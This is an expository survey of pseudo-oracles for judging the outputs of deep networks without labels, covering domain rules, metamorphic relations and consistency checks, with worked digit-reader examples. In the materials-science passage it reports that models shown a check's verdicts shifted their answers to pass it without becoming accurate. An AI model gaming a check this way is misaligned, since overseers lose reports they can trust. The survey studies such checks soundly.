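# Judging the outputs of deep networks without labels: pseudo-oracles built from domain rules, training data and the network itself

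## The problem: judging an answer that nobody has labelled

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers can measure how often it is right on inputs whose correct outputs have been recorded. After release, inputs arrive without correct answers, and a wrong output looks just like a right one. A pseudo-oracle is an automatic check that takes an input and the network's output and returns pass or fail without access to the correct answer. It tests the output against invariants, which are properties that correct outputs should satisfy. These properties can come from knowledge of the task, the training data, or the network's own behaviour. Pseudo-oracles can be wrong, and much of the research on them concerns how often they pass wrong outputs or fail correct ones.

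### A network that reads digits

The usual small test case is a network that classifies handwritten digits, typically from MNIST, a public collection of digit images. Each input is an image of one digit. The network computes a score for each class from 0 to 9 and outputs the class with the highest score. The label of an image is the class recorded as correct.

*Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-based Image Classifiers* (Guerriero, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Naples, describes how developers divide up their labelled images. The network learns from the training set. Developers tune its settings on the validation set and, before release, use another set that the network has never seen to forecast its accuracy (the share of outputs that match the label). The inputs the network receives after release are operational inputs, and the share of those it gets right is its operational accuracy.

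The forecast can be far off. The thesis cites work by Recht and colleagues in which the accuracy of a broad range of models dropped by up to 15% on new data. Labelling the operational inputs too would remedy this, but even with only ten digits to choose from, a person has to look at each image, and a monitored system collects huge numbers of them. Papers on image classifiers most often give cost as the reason for not labelling these inputs.

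Labels can also arrive too late to help. In *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, Murphy, Kaiser and Arias (2007) worked on a program that a company commissioned to rank its devices by how likely they were to fail. Nobody can check such a ranking when it is produced, because the labels arrive only when the devices break. The same paper also describes applications that look for properties of data that their users do not know, so no available person could label the outputs.

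Labels are also scarce before release. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) presents ORBIT, a testing tool that generates images with a simulator, makes them more realistic with a second network, and searches among them for ones likely to make the network under test fail. When no correct answers exist for these images, ORBIT guides the search with substitute oracles. Even existing labels may be wrong. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (2020) looks for problems in the label scheme of ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and warns that a dataset's "ground truth" is not guaranteed to be true.

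### The oracle problem

In software testing, a means of deciding whether an output is correct is called a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978. They define a test oracle as a partial function that maps a record of what the tester did and observed to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict for some records. They also define the ground truth, a purely conceptual oracle that gives the right verdict in every case.

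*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines O(x) as the correct class of image x. A test of an image classifier fails when the network's prediction for x differs from O(x). But anyone who already had O would have no reason to train a network.

Elaine Weyuker made the same observation about conventional programs in 1982. She argued that some programs are "non-testable" because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Murphy and colleagues applied the point to machine learning in 2007, noting that no reliable oracle exists to give the correct output for arbitrary input. Later papers on deep networks often repeat that remark, though for a somewhat different purpose. Murphy and colleagues were looking for bugs in the code of two ranking programs, and they said they were not asking how well the algorithm learns. A digit reader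 with flawless code still misreads digits, and those errors can't be traced to a faulty line.

Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981. To test a non-testable program, testers obtain a second, independently written version and run both on the same inputs. Different results show that at least one version has a fault, but matching results don't rule out a fault that both share. Murphy and colleagues could do this with MartiRank, a ranking algorithm, because it existed in both Perl and C. The two versions produced different rankings when some values were missing from the data, because a comparison operator made the Perl version sort the remaining values incorrectly.

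The term "pseudo-oracle" has since taken on a broader meaning. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) uses it for any automatic means of detecting mispredictions (outputs that differ from the correct answer), whatever knowledge it draws on. A pseudo-oracle can still be a second network, but it can also be a rule about which digits a form accepts.

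### Invariants that are only likely

The other half of the idea comes from program analysis, where an invariant is a property that holds at a certain point in a program, such as a counter never dropping below zero. Programmers seldom write their invariants down, so *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) proposed inferring them by running the program and recording the values of its variables.

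*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes their tool, Daikon, which checks 75 kinds of property, such as "x is constant" or "x is at most y", at the points where procedures begin and end. Daikon keeps the properties that no observed run violated. It also estimates the probability that each property would have appeared by chance, and reports only those for which this probability is below a threshold the user sets.

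The surviving properties are likely invariants, meaning that they held in every run so far but may not hold in the next. In an example from the 2007 paper, Daikon examined a program that manages a stack and reported that no element on the stack was ever null (empty). The program has no such requirement, but the test suite had never pushed a null onto the stack. Human review is a weak safeguard against such errors. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Java programs in which people misclassified half of Daikon's incorrect invariants.

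To turn likely invariants into an oracle, a tester collects them from a first batch of runs and enforces them on every later run. For the digit reader, the labelled images serve as the first batch. If a certain patch of pixels is blank in every 7 in the training set, its blankness is a plausible invariant for 7s, but a 7 written with a bar through the stem can violate it.

### Three sources for the same digit

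In the four-page workshop paper *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero (2020) proposed collecting invariants from very different sources in a single pseudo-oracle. Later papers from Naples call them domain, data and model invariants. To illustrate all three, suppose a user writes a 7 and the network outputs 2.

The domain invariant comes from the way the image arrived. In the 2023 paper from Naples, a hypothetical system has three input forms. One accepts only the digits 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, another only 1, 4 and 7, and the last only 2 and 5. The 7 came in through the form for 1, 4 and 7, where an output of 2 is impossible, so the verdict is fail without anyone inspecting the image. Guerriero calls this the deductive method, because a person states the rule or derives it from other rules. In his own example, a self-driving car gets a fail verdict if the proximity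 alarm is on and the speed is above 0.1 km/h.

For the data invariant, an algorithm uses the training images to learn rules that link pixels to classes. A rule for 7 might require dark pixels along the top bar and light ones at the lower left. If the new image satisfies that rule but the network outputs 2, the verdict is again fail.

The model invariant is based on what happened inside the network, or on its ten scores, and doesn't use the picture. When the network is right, one score is usually much higher than the others. Here the 2 might score 0.46 and the 7 might score 0.43 (invented figures, but typical of a doubtful case). Scores this close break the pattern of correct outputs, so the verdict is again fail.

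The three checks can give different results. If the output had been 1 instead of 2, it would have passed the check against the form, which accepts 1s. Guerriero's thesis includes such a case, in which the network took a 7 for a 1 and a pixel rule caught the error. If the network had also given that 1 a score of 0.99, it would have passed the check on the scores too.

In the 2020 paper, Guerriero also expects the sources to differ in reliability. Domain rules should raise no false alarms but miss many failures. Rules from the training data should catch more, to the extent that the training data resemble the operational inputs. Patterns from the network should catch further kinds of failure, probably with more false alarms, and learning these patterns requires a set of known failures.

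Guerriero's claim that domain rules are 100% accurate assumes that whoever writes them makes no mistakes. For his trial on MNIST, in which the scheme somewhat underestimated the network's reliability, he split the digits into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. As printed, one of the two rules fails any output of 5 or less for an image in the upper group, so it would fail a correctly read 5. This may be only a misprint, but handwritten rules can contain this kind of error when they are put to use.

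### Four outcomes and two rates

Every verdict is a true positive, a false positive, a true negative or a false negative. By convention, "positive" means that the pseudo-oracle judged the network's output to be a misprediction.

| | The output was wrong | The output was correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: fail** | true positive: an 8 read as 7, and caught | false positive: a 4 read as 4, but failed |
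| **Verdict: pass** | false negative: a 5 read as 8, and passed | true negative: a digit read correctly, and passed |

The first three digits in the table come from Guerriero's thesis, which lists verdicts by ICOS, a fuller version of his scheme. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner calls a false negative a miss and a false positive a false alarm.

Two rates summarise the table. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of outputs in each cell:

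- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of mispredictions that get a fail verdict
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct outputs that get a fail verdict

Neither rate means much without the other. A check that fails everything has a detection rate of 100%, and so does its false-alarm rate.

The older testing terms "sound" and "complete" can mislead here. In their survey, Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct outputs (no misses) and complete if it accepts all correct outputs (no false alarms). Guerriero calls his domain rules "incomplete" because they miss failures, but by the survey's definitions they are complete and unsound.

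A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms, because most of a good network's outputs are correct. If 960 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a pseudo-oracle with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 32 of the 40 mispredictions but also fails 48 correct outputs. Of its 80 fail verdicts, 60% are mistaken, and that share rises as the network improves.

### Three tasks that look alike

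The task described so far is to judge a single output. The verdict has to be right for that image, because somebody may act on it, for example by asking a person to check the image.

Estimating accuracy is a different task, because only the total has to be right. The pseudo-oracle in the example failed 80 outputs out of 1,000, so a simple count puts accuracy at 92% when the true figure is 96%. If a better version raised only 8 false alarms and still missed 8 mispredictions, it would fail 40 outputs. The estimate would then be exactly right, although 16 individual verdicts would be wrong, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the total. Some methods for estimating accuracy don't judge individual outputs. *ALT-MAS* (2021) aims to estimate a classifier's performance on an unlabelled test set while requesting as few labels as possible from an oracle.

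Noticing that an input is unusual is a third task, easily confused with the first. SelfOracle, a tool by Stocco and colleagues for self-driving cars, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes rebuilds a strange one badly, so a large error suggests that the car has met conditions nobody prepared it for. Strange inputs probably cause more than their share of mispredictions, but a network that reads digits may still read a 7 with a bar through it correctly and misread a 7 that looks like hundreds in its training set.

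A network's outputs can be wrong even when its inputs look like the training data. Guerriero and colleagues simulate one such case, which they call label shift, by swapping the labels of classes 2 and 7 after training. The images still look like the training images, and the network still classifies them as before, so nearly all of its outputs for 2s and 7s are now wrong.

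## Rules from domain knowledge

A domain invariant rules out certain answers for certain inputs. In *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) give its general form as "if an input belongs to group X, the output cannot be class y". In one of their examples, a camera points at a garden, so a classifier should never label its pictures "airplane". To apply such a rule, a pseudo-oracle needs only the output and one fact about the input's source.

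### What the input forms catch

The digit reader's three input forms sort the digits by shape. The first takes digits without straight lines (0, 3, 6, 8, 9), another takes digits made only of straight lines (1, 4, 7), and the last takes digits that mix lines and curves (2, 5). The rules for these forms catch an error only when the true digit and the output belong to different forms. Write N(a, b) for the number of images of digit a that the network reads as b. Then:

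detection rate = (sum of N(a, b) over pairs on different forms) / (sum of N(a, b) over all pairs with a ≠ b)

For one of the MNIST networks in the paper, the error that the domain rules caught most often was a 9 read as a 4. An 8 read as a 3 passes, because the first form accepts both. The paper also tries a simpler split, with 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other, and this catches a different set of errors:

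| Digit written | Output | Verdict with three forms | Verdict with the split at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | fail | fail |
| 8 | 3 | pass | fail |
| 9 | 7 | fail | pass |
| 8 | 6 | pass | pass |

There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. The three forms detect 62 of them, and the split at 5 detects 50. If a network made all 90 mistakes equally often, the detection rates would be 69% and 56%. But networks make some mistakes far more often than others, so the actual rates can be quite different.

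On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the number of possible confusions that a split divides was a poor guide to how many errors it helped catch. Guerriero and colleagues first separated the six kinds of animal from the four kinds of vehicle, which puts the two confused classes in different groups for 48 of the 90 possible confusions. They then cut the alphabetical list of classes in half, which does so for 50. ICOS, their full pseudo-oracle, caught 61% to 69% of errors with the first split and 85% to 89% with the second. Its other invariants were the same both times, so the domain rules must account for the gap.

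This is probably because networks confuse things that look alike. The alphabetical split separates cats from dogs, deer from horses and cars from trucks, while the sensible grouping keeps each pair together. Real input sources are more likely to group things by kind than by alphabet, so the lower figures are probably closer to what to expect in practice. The result was reversed on MNIST, where ICOS caught 76% to 78% of errors with the three forms and 63% to 66% with the split at 5.

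### The claim of no false alarms

Guerriero and colleagues repeat the 2020 paper's claim that domain rules produce no false positives. Their results seem to support it. Changing the split moved the detection rate by up to 23 percentage points but the false-alarm rate by at most half a point.

The experiment could hardly have given any other result, though. MNIST images don't come from forms, so the experimenters assigned each image to a group according to its true class, which meant a correct output was always in the permitted set. This gave the pseudo-oracle a coarse version of the label. If all ten digits are equally common, identifying one takes about 3.3 bits of information, and the group supplies about 1.5 of them. The rival pseudo-oracles in the same experiments were given no such information. This advantage mattered because the domain rules accounted for most of the errors that ICOS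 caught on MNIST.

In real use, the claim depends on whether the rule is true. The first form relies on users to decide which digits have no straight lines, and many people write a 9 with a straight stem. Because the forms don't overlap, a digit entered through the wrong one gets a fail verdict when the network classifies it correctly. If 1% of digits are entered through the wrong form, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, or roughly 10 false alarms among 960 correct outputs. If the rules also detect 69% of 40 wrong outputs, or about 28, then about a quarter of all fail verdicts are mistaken.

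The programmer also has to code the rule correctly, because one misplaced "or equal to" is enough to turn a rule with no false alarms into one with hundreds. The rule that Guerriero printed in 2020 fails a correctly read 5. Its companion, for digits in the lower group, fails only outputs above 5, so it passes a 3 read as a 5. His results suggest that the mistake is only in the printed text. About 9% of MNIST's digits are 5s, so the printed rule would have failed more than 8% of outputs by itself, but his whole scheme failed only 7.4% to 8.0%.

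Domain rules are independent of the training data. A network trained on wrong labels will repeat them, and so will many checks learned from the same labels. The input forms don't depend on those labels, so their rules can also catch errors from a label swap when the two classes belong to different forms.

### Rules about driving and video

A rule can also describe how the parts of an output should fit together, or how the output should fit what other sensors measure. Guerriero's rule about a self-driving car's proximity alarm is an example. A car moving slowly into a tight parking space may violate this seemingly safe rule while behaving correctly. An accurate version would need exceptions, and each exception could introduce a mistake.

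In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang and colleagues (2020) had developers write these rules as short functions that run on a model's inputs and outputs. For a network that draws boxes around vehicles in video, an assertion called "multibox" flags a frame if three boxes overlap heavily, because three cars can't occupy the same space. Another, "flicker", compares outputs from several frames to flag a vehicle that disappears and then returns.

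Each assertion took at most about 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly selected examples flagged by each assertion and found real model errors in 88% to 100% of them. These percentages measure precision, the share of fail verdicts that are right. They can't replace a detection rate because they leave out the errors the assertions missed.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that uses formally written rules to check the output of a network that detects objects on the road. FAME caught 29 of 31 silent failures, meaning errors that the system gave no sign of. In one, the network stopped reporting a nearby pedestrian whom the monitor had been tracking, although the pedestrian had not left the area. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios.

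This result is good, but the sample is small. Zero false alarms in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per scenario, which would mean many false alarms over a year of driving. The paper attributes the two misses to "a specification gap, not a monitor failure", because the rules didn't cover those cases. That distinction doesn't make a passenger any safer, and nearly every miss with domain rules is a gap in the specification.

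### Physical constraints on scientific answers

Laws of nature have no exceptions, which might make them the safest source of rules. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tests this with models that answer questions about materials, often from images. A program extracts a quantity from the model's reasoning and checks it against one of six constraints. The last column of the table gives the share of fail verdicts that a human reviewer confirmed.

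| Constraint | What the model states | What the program checks | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffraction | the angle of a peak in an X-ray pattern | a peak in the material's reference pattern lies within 0.5° | 77.2% |
| Microscopy | the size of a feature | the feature fits inside the picture | 88.6% |
| Spectra | the position of a peak in a Raman spectrum | a genuine peak lies within 5 cm⁻¹ | 92.7% |
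| Stability | whether a crystal is stable | its computed energy is at most 0.05 eV per atom above that of the most stable alternative | 95.3% |
| Metallicity | whether a material is metallic | its computed band gap is near zero, or clearly above it | 94.7% |
| Magnetism | whether a material is magnetic, and how strongly | its computed magnetization per atom agrees to within a factor of ten | 92.2% |

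The diffraction check uses Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, which relates the angle at which a peak appears to the wavelength of the X-rays (λ) and the distance between layers of atoms (d). The microscopy check uses the image's scale bar. If a bar marked 100 nanometres covers 200 pixels, an image 1,000 pixels wide shows 500 nanometres, so a feature in it can't measure 10 micrometres. This check is loose, since a model that gives 400 nanometres for a 40-nanometre feature still passes.

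The last three checks look up the material in the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties, rather than applying a law. No person labelled these materials for the benchmark, but looking up a crystal's energy before judging the answer "stable" is very close to looking up the answer. As with the input forms, much of these checks' power comes from extra information about the particular input.

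Kurban and colleagues tested the checks before using them to score models. They planted false values in real reference data, at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and all six checks found every one. They also found a bug in the magnetism check. It compared computed values with exactly zero, so it misfired on 82 of 3,000 materials, whose magnetization was tiny but not zero.

Planted errors can show that a check catches the errors its designers thought of, but real models make others. They also reveal little about how often a check fails acceptable answers. A reviewer therefore went through at least 100 fail verdicts of each kind on real answers. The diffraction check did worst, with 23 mistaken fails. In 16 of those, the stated angle was within 1° of a real peak but just outside the check's 0.5° tolerance. That tolerance was a person's choice and doesn't follow from Bragg's law.

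Only one person did each audit, which Kurban and colleagues list as a limitation. The audits also cover only fail verdicts, so finding the false-alarm rate would require reviewing answers that passed as well, to establish how many acceptable answers there were in total.

The nine models in the study satisfied the constraints in 55.5% to 77.4% of cases. These figures measure agreement with the constraints rather than accuracy, which the study tests separately for three of them. To count as correct, a diffraction answer had to be within 0.1° of the true peak, whereas the constraint allowed 0.5°. An answer about spectra had to be within 2 cm⁻¹ of a real peak, and one about stability had to match the Materials Project's strict label.

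For each of the twelve combinations of four models and three constraints, Kurban and colleagues calculated the share of answers on which the two tests disagreed. The mean of these shares was 22.2%. This includes both wrong answers that passed the constraint and right answers that failed it, so it is not the share of passing answers that are wrong.

The reasons for the disagreement differ by constraint. On diffraction, models' answers were often wrong but close enough to pass, including 36 of 62 answers from one model. On stability, much of the disagreement arose because the two tests define "stable" differently. In a random sample of 3,000 materials, the definitions disagreed on 19%. In every such case, the material was close enough to stable to satisfy the constraint but unstable under the strict label. For these materials, the answer "unstable" would match the label but fail the constraint.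 On spectra, the tests disagreed on only 4% to 11% of answers, mostly because the models' answers failed both.

The 22.2% depends heavily on where people set the thresholds, and it was 41.8% before Kurban and colleagues corrected their check on spectra. I would not apply the figure to any other domain, but constraints there can also pass wrong answers because they are too loose, or reject right ones because they define their terms differently from the label.

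Passing a check is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the model has seen the check's verdicts. In another experiment, four models were shown each violation in their diffraction and spectra answers and could revise those answers up to twice. All four then passed more often, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rising from 37.3% to 63.9%. Just asking the models to double-check had no significant effect, so the verdicts caused the gain. But after the revisions, only 29.8% of the diffraction answers and 9.9% of the spectra answers were accurate. Kurban and colleagues conclude that most of the gain was "retreat, not correction", meaning that the models had moved to values the check would accept.

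### Who writes the rules

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) examines how practitioners use domain knowledge to check deployed systems. Some teams write explicit assertions, for example that a customer's age must lie between 0 and 120, although even this rule has an exception, since Jeanne Calment lived to 122. Some also check whether the model predicts each outcome about as often as they expect. One practitioner said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Much of the domain knowledge never becomes a rule, because it exists only in the judgment of analysts and product teams who notice when outputs look odd.

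Guerriero and colleagues also wrote their rules by hand, but they suggest that software might one day infer rules from information about the system's surroundings. Another option now is to have a language model read a document and turn it into checks. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from ordinary software.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. Of these, 54 deal with general-purpose software and only two with machine-learning systems. The review excludes studies that test language models themselves and work on hardware. Its findings are therefore only weak evidence about rules for a network's outputs.

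In 65 of the 83 studies, the language model writes a check that some other mechanism then applies. The most common complaint about correctness is weak or missing assertions, which 38 studies report, while only 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. In 44 studies, the researchers saw the model hallucinate, meaning here that it asserted behaviour the software doesn't have. These figures are counts of studies that mention a problem, not error rates, and Mughal and Bilal warn that a problem may be more or less common than the reports suggest. Only 13 studies tested their oracles by injecting faults to see whether the oracles caught them.

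The review also records what a person could cite to defend a verdict. In 35 studies this is a written description of what the software should do, and in 17 it is only what the language model already knew. The same distinction is useful for the digit reader. If a language model drafts a rule from the specification of the input forms, the rule can be wrong, but anyone can check it against the specification. There is nothing to check the rule against if the model only assumed that such forms accept certain digits.

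Some studies of narrower tasks report error rates. *DeCon* (2025) examined assertions that four older language models wrote for ordinary programs. About 62.4% were unusable, because they either didn't compile (8.3%) or compiled but were incorrect (54.1%). *AssertLLM2* (2026) tested newer models on 83 hardware designs. The strongest commercial models wrote valid syntax nearly 95% of the time, and a formal tool could prove more than 70% of their assertions true of the design. These results are better, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. Even the newer models had trouble writing assertions that could distinguish a faulty design from a sound one.

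A rule can also be useless because it never applies. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes this problem in hardware, where a language model may write a rule about a signal that doesn't exist in the design. The rule's condition never occurs, so the verification tool reports the rule as proven. Similarly, with only three input forms, a rule about digits from a fourth would never fail an output. It would raise no false alarms on thousands of correctly labelled digits, but testing it on planted errors would reveal the defect, because it would pass them all.

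## Relations between answers to related inputs

Most rules from domain knowledge judge one output at a time. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. It can catch errors that single-output rules miss, such as a user's 8 read as a 3. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, runs the network on both versions, and compares the outputs.

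Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, explain the method with a program that computes sines. For any number x, sin(π + x) = −sin(x). If the program returns 0.64 for 0.7 and −0.60 for π + 0.7, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still tell that at least one result is wrong. The source input is 0.7, and the follow-up input is π + 0.7.

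### A rotated digit and a negated question

The simplest relation is equality. Rotating a handwritten digit by five degrees doesn't change which digit it is, so the network should output the same class for both images. If it classifies an 8 as a 3 but the rotated copy as an 8, the test fails.

Other relations require the answer to change. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked language models for the probability that over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and separately for the probability that half or less will be. Exactly one of these will be true, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, are inconsistent.

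Forecasts seldom add up to exactly 1, so the check needs a tolerance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat the probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happens. If a model gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, then:

violation = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

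For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the two square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and the violation is 0.010. This just reaches Paleka and colleagues' limit of 0.01, so the pair fails. With q = 0.51, the violation is only about 0.0001, and the pair passes. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but their violation is about 0.057, because the formula gives the same gap a larger violation when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

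Fluri and colleagues give the general form. If the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy some relation P, then their correct answers y₁, y₂, … must satisfy some relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The tester puts the model's answers in place of the unknown y's. If Q then fails, the model's answers can't all be correct.

### What each verdict proves

For a written 8 and its turned copy, there are four main cases:

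| Output for the original | Output for the copy | Verdict | As a judgement of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | pass | correct |
| 3 | 8 | fail | error caught |
| 8 | 3 | fail | false alarm |
| 3 | 3 | pass | error missed |

A fail verdict proves that at least one output is wrong, but it doesn't show which. In the third row, the network classified the user's digit correctly and misclassified only an image that the tester made.

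A relation can often be violated even when the original output is correct. Tian and colleagues took photographs that a network had classified correctly and painted plain colours over everything except the main object. The object was still there, so the class should have stayed the same. For 18 networks trained on ImageNet, between 8.79% and 18.83% of the correct outputs violated this relation. Tian and colleagues were looking for these violations because they wanted to find outputs that were right for the wrong reason, for example because the network had recognised the background. But for a pseudo-oracle that has to judge the original output, the violations are false alarms. The best of the networks classified about 827 of every 1,000 photographs correctly, and about 73 of those correct outputs would fail. A gentler change, such as a small rotation, would probably cause fewer false alarms.

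A pass verdict proves even less, because a consistent error satisfies the relation. After the label swap between 2s and 7s, the network assigns the same outdated class to a 7 and its rotated copy, so the relation misses nearly all of these errors. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives 50% to every question passes their checks on negation and paraphrase.

*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, a 2026 study by Li, Yang and colleagues, tests a network that replaces a slow physical simulation of fluid flowing around a cylinder. The network predicts the flow at the points of a mesh. One relation requires the predictions to stay the same when the tester renumbers the points, and another requires a mirrored channel to produce a mirrored flow. The relations detected five of the ten faults that Li and colleagues planted in the system.

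One of the missed faults doubled the network's output. It doubled both the original and the mirrored flow, so the two still matched. Another fault erased the sideways part of the flow. The renumbering relation detected this fault in all six trained versions of the network when it affected 99% of the points, chosen by number. When it affected every point, the error was consistent across related inputs, so no relation detected it in any version.

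### Whether the method needs labels

Guerriero and colleagues say metamorphic testing only partly addresses the oracle problem. They write that in image classification, testers generate new images from images with known labels, so the method is "not applicable to test arbitrary images with unknown labels".

If a tester rotates an image labelled 7, the copy keeps the label, so an output of 2 for the copy is definitely wrong. This is a good way to get more labelled test images, but an image that arrives after release has no label to pass on.

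Comparing two outputs needs no label, though. You can rotate an unlabelled image and check whether the network's answer changes. Guerriero and colleagues don't deny this, since they limit their claim to "this way of applying" the method, but they leave open this use, which would have suited their own pseudo-oracle.

A single comparison isn't enough to prove that the network's output for an unlabelled image is right or wrong. A pseudo-oracle could fail the original whenever the pair disagrees, and accept the false alarms from the third row of the table. More copies would help. If the network classifies four slightly rotated copies as 8 and only the original as 3, the original is more likely to be the mistake, although the network could have misclassified all four copies. A developer who is looking for weaknesses, or choosing between two networks, can use the violations without knowing which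 output is wrong.

### Invariance as a sign of accuracy

Choosing between networks by their consistency works only if the more consistent ones are also more accurate. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022), Deng, Gould and Zheng tested this on 150 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using eight test sets that included ordinary photographs, sketches, artworks and blurred images. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and separately removed its colour.

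Their measure, effective invariance, combines agreement with confidence. Let p be the network's highest score for the original image and p′ its highest score for the changed one:

effective invariance = √(p × p′) if both images get the same class, and 0 otherwise

If a network classifies both images as "dog" with scores of 0.81 and 0.64, the invariance value is 0.72. If it classifies one as "dog" and the other as "cat", the value is 0. The network's invariance on a test set is the average of these values over all images, and calculating it requires no labels. Deng and colleagues preferred this to standard measures of the distance between two sets of scores, because those measures can rate two predictions as nearly identical when both have low confidence and name different classes.

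Deng and colleagues found that more invariant networks were also more accurate. On six of the test sets, the linear and rank correlations between accuracy and rotation invariance were both above 0.840. For invariance to colour removal, they were above 0.820. The other two test sets were so hard that 83 of the networks scored below 20% on them. The linear correlation there was still at least 0.880, but the rank correlation was as low as 0.703. A single network also tended to be more accurate on test sets where its invariance was higher.

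These correlations are strong, but they compare whole networks or whole test sets and don't give a detection rate. A network with high average invariance can still misread a particular photograph and its rotated copy in the same way. Part of the result may also come from the confidence scores rather than from the relation. If a network's scores couldn't change under rotation, p and p′ would always be equal, and its effective invariance would be its average confidence.

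### Answers that no person can supply

People could label the photographs with enough time and money, but Fluri and colleagues focused on tasks where no person can supply the answer. One of their cases was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a position is, but anyone who knows the rules can see that some pairs of positions must be equally good. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change the position's value. If a player has only one legal move, making that move doesn't change the value either.

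The chess engine Leela rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected 200,000 artificial boards without pawns. Ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about 180 boards). When they swapped the two players' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of games, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

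Eight times as much search reduced the number of such blunders by Leela by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an algorithm that bred positions to maximise the inconsistency, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A violation rate therefore depends on how the tester picks the inputs, and a rate from random positions can badly understate the risk if someone is trying to provoke mistakes.

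Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table gives the share of "strong" violations, which score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sporting records, do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
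| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Part of the gap between the last row and the others may come from the scoring. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference slightly over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For a question and its negation, the total has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

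Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Recognizing this inconsistency doesn't require knowing the right bail decision. But the low rate isn't evidence of good decisions. The researchers think the model was consistent because each case had only a few features, which made it easy to apply a simple rule, whether or not the rule was good.

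These experiments couldn't show whether inconsistent forecasts are also inaccurate, since nobody yet knew the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues could test this because their questions were settled after the models' training data ended but before the analysis. Some questions came from prediction markets and others from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

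They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models. The table shows five of the checks. The middle columns give the share of question sets on which OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, exceeded the limit of 0.01. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between violations and the Brier score. A high positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

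| Check | o1-mini, market questions | o1-mini, news questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P or Q" is at least as likely as either alone, and at most as likely as their sum | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "P and Q" is no likelier than either alone, and not too unlikely given both | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
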